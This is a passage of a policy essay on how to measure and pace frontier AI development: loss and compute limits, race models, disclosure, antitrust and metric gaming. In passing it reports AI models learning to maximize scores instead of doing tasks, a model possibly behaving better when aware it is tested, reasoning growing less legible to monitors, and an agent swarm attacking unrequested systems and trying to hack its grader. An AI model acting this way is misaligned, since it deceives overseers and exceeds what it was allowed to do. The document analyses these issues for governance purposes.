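Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objections are to using loss as a limit.

The most obvious problem with setting one loss limit for every developer is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The table below combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores come from Kaplan's article, as reported by 机器之心. The limit of 0.89 is invented.

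| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Allowed under a limit of 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

The limit would block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss also failed to track scores at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan, as quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

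Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If developers had adopted a limit of 0.89 in 2023, it would apparently have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the whole shift to reasoning models.

Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would miss. Among the 19 open models, capability scores at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about 52% of the pace (range 35% to 75%) would remain even if pretraining stopped improving. The remaining share would probably be higher under a real limit, because labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Still, if the result also held for closed labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit would halve the pace and roughly cancel the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

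Loss is also a misleading measure of speed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, but that its capability scores hadn't accelerated as much. A regulator that used the loss figure to measure research acceleration would think OpenAI had sped up far more than Anthropic, whose speedup of about two times is based on a capability index.

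### How labs might respond to a loss limit

Kaplan also objects that a lab could easily make its loss look worse. Labs usually make progressively smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A lab near the limit could change this schedule, or add a second training objective, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so they wouldn't object. By contrast, a lab that wanted to lower its score on a test of finished models would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

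That argument is strong for products but weaker for models that a lab uses only for its own research, which matter most here. These models have no customers, so the lab loses no sales if it reports a poor score. It could report the score from a weak configuration and give its researchers a better one. Loss may still be harder to game than most alternatives, as Davidmanheim argues, though Davidmanheim agrees that a lab determined to sabotage the measure could do so easily.

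The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone might make AI less safe. Labs would take smaller, cheaper base models and train them more with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for this stage, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

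Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models, which had base models of different strengths but similar later training. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. According to 机器之心, Kaplan concedes that the evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The audit also didn't include a small base model with much heavier reinforcement learning, which a loss limit would encourage.

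OpenAI, however, found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. Whether they will improve fast enough is uncertain, and the answer largely determines which stage of training is more dangerous to leave unlimited.

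A limit could also let progress build up. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's point that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. If a lab held at 0.70 found improvements worth 0.01 every three months, its next model could jump to 0.66 after a year. The limit would have delayed that model but made the step much larger.

### Anthropic's alternative

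Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement: a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; a direct test of whether the model can evade monitoring; and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research and how involved people remain. 机器之心 reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedding outside evaluators, who could test models before release.

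A single limit for every developer covers more of the danger, but it requires figures that are more comparable. A model's capability score depends on the configuration testers run it in. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models ran in their public one. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but some of that three-point gap may come from the difference in configuration. On these scores, Fable 5.2 would exceed a limit of 178 and GPT-6.2 Astra would not.

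A limit on capability score and a limit on loss can also restrict different models at the same firm. Anthropic's internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and a score of 177.4. A loss limit of 0.240 would block the internal model and allow Opus, but a score limit of 177 would do the reverse. If a lab has to satisfy both limits, neither model is allowed. If the measures only inform a judgement, someone has to decide how much each one counts, and two labs may decide differently.

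The measure of AI's contribution to research is the least developed part, since OpenAI has no equivalent to the figures Anthropic publishes for it. Embedded evaluators could apply one method at both firms, but there is no agreed method yet.

### What happened to the compute threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a common threshold of 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model and trigger safety duties, according to 机器之心.

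Training compute is about as comparable across developers as a measure can be. An operation is the same at every firm, and a developer can calculate the total before training starts. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Outsiders can make a rough estimate from the number of chips and the length of the run.

But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan disclosed this in the same article, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same that day. This is because algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than loss is. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a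 single run. 凤凰网科技 reports that he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs need it for experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and the main training run.

A duty that applies to each model above the threshold would therefore miss most of the year's Claude releases. A duty that applies to any developer with at least one model above the threshold might still cover Anthropic, but it would miss a developer that reached the frontier without training such a model. Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, this tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress. After that, legislators would need to lower the threshold again, and each cut would cover more developers whose inefficient models pose little danger.

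The number meant the same thing at every developer throughout, but its relation to danger changed, and better standardisation would not have prevented that. Loss has some advantage over a count of operations because it reflects gains in efficiency that the count misses. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute for this reason. But reinforcement learning has similarly weakened the link between loss and capability, so a limit on loss would also need regular revision.

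### What a limit on acceleration would still need

Suppose a legislature wanted to prohibit any developer's research from running more than three times as fast as in 2024. It would have to specify whether the limit applied to coding, research as a whole or capabilities, and it would need a common reference pace. If each firm used its own 2024 pace, the rule would be a common multiple, which favors firms that were already fast, and a company founded in 2025 would have no baseline. An industry-wide reference pace would solve both problems, but only if testers had scored every firm's models on one index under the same conditions.

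The estimates would also have to be much more precise. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for Anthropic as about 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, a firm reported at 2 might be well under a limit of 3 or already at it. A court would need a rule for these cases, such as using the top of the range, and firms would then argue over how to calculate the range.

Even a precise estimate of acceleration would come late. A developer can measure loss during a training run and stop before it crosses a limit, but acceleration shows up only over several models and many months. A developer could therefore learn in October that its research had been running too fast since June. It would then have to slow down by restricting something it directly controls, such as the number of agents or the computing power for experiments.

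Limiting those inputs from the start may be more practical. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the computing power that companies spend on improving AI capabilities. All developers already share this unit, so the difficulty is deciding which uses count. The definition has to ensure that tightening the limit slows progress, remain effective when companies relabel their work, and be clear enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some activities, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

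## Watching a race between developers

Even a government that sets no limits may want to follow the competition between developers, because a close race can tempt firms to be less careful. It would want to know who leads and by how much, whether the lead is growing, whether firms speed up in response to each other, and whether any firm is cutting safety work to catch up. Self-reported acceleration figures are poor evidence on all these questions. Tests of released models show a good deal about who leads and by how much, but very little about safety work.

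### What outsiders can measure

Anyone can estimate a lead by testing released models. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its capability index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 150. The confidence intervals overlapped, so it was unclear from the index which of the three was ahead. All three scored clearly higher than Meta's best model, which scored 133.

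Release dates let an observer convert a gap in points into a gap in time. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 145 in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April, so Moonshot was roughly seven months behind. Acceleration figures would not have shown this, since a firm that has doubled its pace may be leading or trailing. If firms count different things, comparing their figures can even put them in the wrong order.

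The same scores show whether a lead is growing or shrinking. In August 2025, GPT-5 was six points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. By December, GPT-5.2 was two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic seems to have closed most of the gap, but each score could be off by about three points. A regulator should therefore wait for another model or two before relying on this trend.

It is harder to tell whether firms are reacting to each other. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Six days is too short to train a frontier model, so the firms may have hurried out models they had already finished, or the timing may be a coincidence. A regulator would need dated records from inside each firm, showing for example whether it moved computing power to a new training run just after a rival's launch. These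 records can be in the firm's own units, because the regulator is comparing the firm with itself before and after the launch.

Comparing a firm with its own past also works best for detecting safety cuts, which a capability index can't detect. If a firm used to test each model for twelve weeks and now tests for five, the drop is worrying whatever its rivals do. Theory and experiment differ somewhat on when to expect such cuts. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models technology races between states, finds that if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind itself causes unsafe development. A regulator should therefore track testing time throughout the race, not only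 when two firms draw level.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Outside measures have one main weakness, which is that they miss models that firms use internally before release. Suppose two firms each finish a model that scores 180 in January and one that scores 190 in June. One firm releases its models immediately, and the other keeps each model in-house for five months. In June, outsiders will see scores of 190 and 180 and think the first firm is ten points ahead, when the two are level.

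This error matters more as AI does more of the research. A firm can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so one that looks ten points behind may be about to pull ahead. Estimates of a firm's computing power show roughly how much research it could do, but not how well it uses its chips or what it has already built.

To close the gap, someone has to test every firm's internal models on a shared index under the same conditions, so that the scores are comparable across developers, and record when staff began using the models. The firms' own estimates of their acceleration would still be unnecessary.

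### The call for a coordinated slowdown

Outside access is also central to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

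Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. It means that firms take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
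3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei calls the evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*". Verification matters because a firm that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

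OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that the person proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also criticises Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors influence banks because they are backed by serious government penalties, which METR cannot threaten. By November, Amodei had moved closer to this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

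### Why firms need to see each other stop

The economists Fudenberg and Koh model why a slowdown depends on monitoring. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, and this risk doesn't fall as the technology advances.

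Suppose a firm assumes its rival will stand still. If another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, it continues. Once the gain has fallen to 2% and the risk has risen to 2%, it stops. When firms can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium of the model, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue either.

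If firms take too long to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever is also an equilibrium, and it leads to certain disaster. Faster detection rules out that equilibrium. Firms may still overshoot the stopping point, because each would prefer to stop second, but as the detection delay gets shorter, the upper bound on the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because waiting becomes less risky and a firm that would have stopped unconditionally may now wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

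In the model, stopping is permanent, but a real developer could restart a training run the day after an inspection, so a real slowdown would need continuous monitoring. Even then, each firm needs to know only whether its rival has stopped, not how good its rival's AI models are.

### Checking compliance without ranking firms

Suppose firm A uses 100 units of computing power for capability research and firm B uses 40, and each agrees to cut its use by a quarter. An evaluator inside each firm compares current use with the declared baseline and reports only "kept" or "broken", so neither firm learns how much the other uses. The evaluators need access and a fixed definition of capability research, but they don't need to measure A and B on the same scale. Computing power suits this kind of check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026)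 quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

It is harder to negotiate the cut without ranking the firms. After the cut, A has 75 units and B has 30, so B may object that the deal preserves A's lead. Someone has to know both firms' totals to judge whether the terms are fair, although that could be a government rather than the firms.

A common limit on pretraining loss, of the kind Pachocki proposed, requires the same test at every firm. The evaluators could still keep the scores private and announce only whether each firm had stayed within the limit. These announcements would reveal a little about each firm's progress. If the limits were 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the evaluators announced each time a firm reached one, rivals could track its loss to within 0.01. Fewer limits, spaced further apart, would reveal less.

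### How knowing the gap can raise the danger

Publishing a ranking of developers may make a race between them more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which information about rivals can increase the risk of disaster.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

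If two teams have an enmity of 1 and each knows only its own capability, each team's best strategy is to set safety at half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, and if it wins, the risk of disaster is 25%. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader sets safety equal to its lead, again up to 1. The team at 1.5 then chooses full safety against a rival at 0.5, with zero risk, but cuts safety to 0.2 against a rival at 1.3, with an 80% risk.

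Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When *μ* is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners, and the risk falls whatever the teams know. It falls faster under secrecy, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everything is public, two strong teams will also take risks if they are close in skill. Public information is safer when there is less enmity and *μ* is low, as in the last row.

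If real firms published comparable figures, each would know its rivals' capability as well as its own. If Anthropic says that its research is running twice as fast as in 2025, OpenAI learns about Anthropic's trend but can't calculate the gap between them. It could if both firms published their internal models' scores on one index. The race model is therefore a reason to worry about published rankings, but much less of a reason to worry about published trends.

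The model also leaves out agreements between teams, which are the purpose of pacing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

### How luck changes the result

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption in a model of two competing states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores after subtracting safety, the first wins with probability

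*P* = e^(*m* *k*₁) / (e^(*m* *k*₁) + e^(*m* *k*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model.

Learning a rival's capability has two opposing effects. States that find they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety to win. The second effect is larger only when small leads are decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where *m* measures how decisive a lead is, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above about 6 and safer below that. When luck matters more, cutting safety improves a state's chances less, so even close rivals are less tempted to do it.

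Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States, believing it was behind, built up its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented this buildup. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was a close second and started to race. These examples were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

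For AI, the answer depends on whether a small lead lasts. The top developers have often overtaken one another, which suggests a low *m*. But *m* could be much higher if AI that builds better AI lets a small lead compound, as Amodei worries it will. The leading firms also seem close, with only three points between the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in Anthropic's own comparison. Publishing the exact gap is most dangerous when a race is both close and decisive. But firms can already test each other's released models, so most of the added danger would come from publishing scores for unreleased ones.

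Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This fits AI better than the original assumption, since a trailing developer also runs risky experiments. If winner and loser affect safety equally and enmity is 0.9, each side's safety can fall by 45% in the version where neither side knows any capabilities. Each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. A regulator that watched only the leader would miss the trailing developer's half of the risk.

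### Why Anthropic withheld its evidence

Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its concern is that a rival might learn how to do research faster, whereas in the race models a firm learns how far ahead its rival is and decides to take more risks.

The two concerns call for different redactions. A score of 180 reveals a firm's position but not how it got there, while a description of a useful experiment may mainly reveal a method. Anthropic let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which might encourage rivals to hurry.

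The stated reason for the redactions is plausible, and it fits Amodei's admission in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, so outsiders can't tell how much of the motive is safety. A regulator that could read the redacted passages could at least check whether each one would help a competitor.

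### Antitrust law

Developers that want to compare figures directly also face a legal problem. US antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves ("per se") and judges others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits. Exchanging information can be lawful, but current figures about a rival's costs, capacity or plans are sensitive because they help competitors coordinate.

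A joint slowdown is even riskier because it can look like an agreement to restrict output. Transparency would let each member see whether the others were cheating, which would stabilize a cartel as well as a slowdown. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a verified pause in June, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

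Several proposals aim to reduce the legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, and explores how policy could allow such cooperation while preserving the core principles of competition law. According to Lawfare, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance, without new legislation, saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and set out another way to structure safety talks.

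A government could avoid much of the difficulty by setting the limit in law and collecting the figures itself. Firms would then not need to make an agreement with each other or see each other's data.

### Who should see the figures

Public disclosure lets anyone check a developer's arithmetic and gives voters a say. Anthropic itself wrote, in the post that Wheatley covers, that developers should do everything possible to narrow the gap between what they know and what the public knows. But rivals can read public disclosures too, and when disclosure is voluntary, firms can use it to influence them. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) notes that firms in patent races may reveal progress to signal their strength or to scare cautious competitors into dropping out. A regulator that relied on voluntary figures would therefore be using information that firms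 had released partly to shape their rivals' beliefs.

Disclosing information only to an assessor protects more secrets than publishing it, and lets the assessor look more closely. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and could tell the public that its wording was too reassuring. But an assessor that works by invitation can examine only the firms that invite it, and can't penalise any of them. It could rank developers only if several of them gave it similar access and allowed it to combine what it learned.

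Disclosure only to a regulator is best suited to ranking developers. The regulator can compare internal models and act on what it finds, while each firm still knows only its own position. But a leak or cyberattack could expose every developer at once, and the public couldn't easily tell whether the regulator was ignoring a warning. The regulator's behaviour might also reveal the ranking, for example if it always inspected the leader first.

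Compliance with a slowdown is different, because checking it serves its purpose only if rivals learn the result soon. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is reasonable for a study of why research has accelerated. But a firm that had paused might well restart if it had to wait eleven weeks to learn whether its competitor had paused too. Embedded evaluators could disclose only whether a firm was complying, with weekly updates, and leave the scores with the regulator.

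## What a common standard would cost

If a regulator made every developer measure research acceleration the same way and published the results, readers could easily be misled about which firms had accelerated most. Given figures of 1.6 for firm A, 1.9 for firm B and 2.1 for firm C, they would conclude that C had accelerated most and A least, even if that ranking were wrong. The standard would have other drawbacks too.

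### A ranking of three firms

METR's best estimate for Anthropic was about 2, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If that range applied to all three firms, with every value equally likely for each, the published order would have a one in six chance of being right, no better than picking one of the six possible orders at random.

That is too pessimistic, because an estimate of 2.1 is some evidence of a higher true value than an estimate of 1.6. METR's range implies that an estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Suppose each firm's true figure has a 95% chance of being within that factor of its published figure, and the errors are independent and lognormal. The published order then has about a 40% chance of being right. Firm C has a 58% chance of being the fastest, and there is an 18% chance that A has accelerated more than C.

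Actual estimates have changed by this much. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and METR's report six weeks later put it at about 1.9.

The uncertainty may also differ between firms. An outside team might spend months examining one firm, while another relies on a staff survey. METR thought the survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Listing both firms' results in the same unit would make them look equally reliable.

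A common method does make rankings more reliable in one respect, because the firms' figures then share some of their errors. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it analysed the benchmarks. If an assessor made the same choices for every firm, a bad choice would tend to push all the figures in the same direction and so affect their order less. If three quarters of the variance in the errors were common to all three firms, the chance that the published order is right would rise from 40% to 64%.

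### League tables of schools and hospitals

British statisticians had a similar argument in the 1990s, when the government began to publish school exam results and hospital statistics that newspapers turned into league tables. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) argued that measurable uncertainty inherently limits how precisely anyone can compare institutions. The Department for Education hoped to make comparisons consistent by adjusting results for pupils' earlier attainment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought this was an improvement, but warned that adjusted tables have many of the same flaws as raw ones.

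Comparison is difficult partly because a single institution treats few people in a year. Suppose 10 of 100 babies die in one hospital's intensive care unit and 14 of 100 die in another's. The 95% intervals are about 4% to 16% and 7% to 21%, so we can't reliably tell the units apart. With 1,000 babies in each unit, the intervals would barely overlap.

*Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* found that the ranks of nine real units had wide, overlapping confidence intervals and fluctuated substantially over six years. Marshall and Spiegelhalter likewise called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable" in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, and warned that institutions with few cases may receive undeserved blame or credit. Foley and Goldstein (2012), in *Measuring success*, described the use of league tables as still highly contentious.

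More data wouldn't always produce a clear ranking. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter give the example of two institutions, one better with people who start from a low baseline and the other with people who start from a high one, so which is better for someone depends on that person's baseline. Similarly, one AI developer may have accelerated most at well-specified coding and another at open-ended research, and their ranking would depend on the mix of tasks in the index.

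Like these hospitals, several AI developers may be close together while the public wants to know who is first. But uncertainty about a hospital's performance comes largely from chance and shrinks as cases accumulate, whereas much of the uncertainty about a developer's acceleration comes from definitions and assumptions, which more data of the same kind won't resolve. Averaging over several years, which helps with hospitals, would also make a sudden acceleration harder to see.

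Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's models treat institutions as members of a population of broadly similar ones, which lets statisticians pull extreme estimates towards the average. There are too few AI developers for this to work well, and officials can't simply assume that the developers are similar.

Still, data that produce unreliable rankings can be useful. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter report that American programmes on deaths among Medicare patients and after heart surgery were heavily criticised at first, but were becoming reasonable tools for quality control as they took account of more detail about patients. Marshall and Spiegelhalter suggest that further analysis can help identify the few institutions worth reviewing. An AI regulator could use developers' figures in the same way. With the errors assumed above, a firm at 5 would almost certainly have accelerated more than a firm at 2,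 even though nobody could confidently rank the firms at 1.6, 1.9 and 2.1.

### Gaming

Suppose a law requires an outside review once AI leads 30% of a developer's research. A firm at 35% could get below the threshold by adding a human sign-off to some tasks, so that they count as work on which AI only "collaborates". This would strengthen human control if the people signing off direct the work, but not if one employee approves 200 tasks in an afternoon.

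Firms could game other measures too. A limit on agent workdays per researcher would encourage a firm to run its agents through a contractor, or to classify more of its staff as researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that firms could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers might play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. Firms may also train models on the tests used to evaluate them.

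Even without penalties, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a firm has inflated a score. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, suggests the company may optimise heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its capability score above what independent tests show. METR raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

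Letting each firm choose its own metric doesn't solve the problem of gaming, since a firm can pick a measure that already suits it. Under a common standard, once one firm finds a loophole, the others can copy it, but inspectors also have only one set of loopholes to learn. And if regulators and investors see the same public figure, a firm that understates its progress to avoid a duty also looks slower to its investors.

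### Banks that rated the same loans

Bank regulators have dealt with self-measurement for much longer. A bank needs capital, such as shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Regulators divide this capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Many large banks calculate the weights with their own models, so a lower risk estimate lets them hold less capital.

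The Basel Committee sets international standards for banks. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large international banks assessed the same set of borrowers. The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about how likely each was to default and how much the bank would then lose. Against a benchmark capital ratio of 10%, these differences could move the ratios of some outlier banks by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range. At those extremes, one bank could report 8% and another 12% with the same loans and the same capital.

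This is the same problem as the unknown factor *k* in AI developers' figures. A supervisor could have used one bank's models to see which of its borrowers were riskier, but comparing that bank's capital ratio with another's would have been misleading. The committee also found, using data from more than 100 major banks, that most of the variation in their average risk weights reflected real differences in what they owned. A standard that made every bank's average the same would have removed this useful information along with the inconsistency.

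The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) let banks keep using internal models, with restrictions. It introduced an "output floor", which means a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's own models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a required ratio of 10%, it then needs $7.25 billion of capital instead of $6 billion. The committee also stopped banks from using the most flexible type of model for loans to financial institutions and large companies, and from using any internal model for shares.

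The Basel Committee gave two reasons for restricting banks' own risk models. Banks have an incentive to minimise the risk weights that set their capital requirements, and some assets default too rarely for anyone to model them reliably. Leaving risk weights inconsistent across banks had also done harm. According to the Committee's *Basel III* (2017), many stakeholders lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the peak of the financial crisis.

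Like banks, AI developers measure themselves and may have an interest in the result. But bank supervisors could calculate a floor using a standard method, and AI research has no equivalent. Defaults eventually show whether a bank's estimates were too low, at least for common types of loan. The banks disagreed most about loans to governments, which rarely default, and the committee thought the lack of data might be part of the reason. AI research resembles government lending more closely, since no record of past catastrophes shows which level of automation is dangerous.

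### Standards that go out of date

The Basel Committee published its comparison in July 2013 and agreed on the floor in December 2017. The floor was to start at 50% in January 2022 and rise to 72.5% in January 2027, more than thirteen years after the comparison. By contrast, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

Even that timetable didn't settle the matter. In March 2026 US regulators issued new proposals that rescinded their 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Wilkes writes in *Europe's next chore* (2026) that the US rejection of the output floor left the European Union with difficult decisions. By November, Walker was comparing European reform options in *Rewriting the output floor* (2026). These options would affect banks differently, with some gaining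 and others losing from the changes on market risk. Developers would also know which of them gained from each clause of an AI standard, and they could bargain again at every revision.

A standard can also remain in place after people have stopped using the rules it is based on. Basel's previous floor relied on the original Basel I rules, which many banks and jurisdictions no longer applied. Countries had also interpreted that floor differently, so it hadn't produced comparable figures.

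AI metrics become outdated much faster. AI already writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, so a standard based on that share could record a further rise of less than ten percentage points. A trigger set at a doubling of the share would be useless, because a share above 50% can't double. Tests of models have the same limit. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capabilities by February 2026.

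Changes in how people work can also make a measure misleading, even one with no upper limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now use AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates measures based on the time each task takes. A programmer who used to finish one task in two hours and now finishes three in parallel in the same time has tripled their output, but each task still takes two hours. METR is revising its studies and exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts. A law that specified hours per task as the measure would have slowed this revision.

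The choice of metric can determine the answer even before any metric becomes outdated. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four capability measures, so a regulator that had standardised on the fourth might have concluded that little had changed.

A firm's own metrics also go out of date, but the firm can replace them within weeks, without its rivals' consent. Pistillo and colleagues, who favour a common standard, accept that it would have to change. They propose that a government task force write a first version "at speed" and that the government strengthen it over time.

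### What the template leaves out

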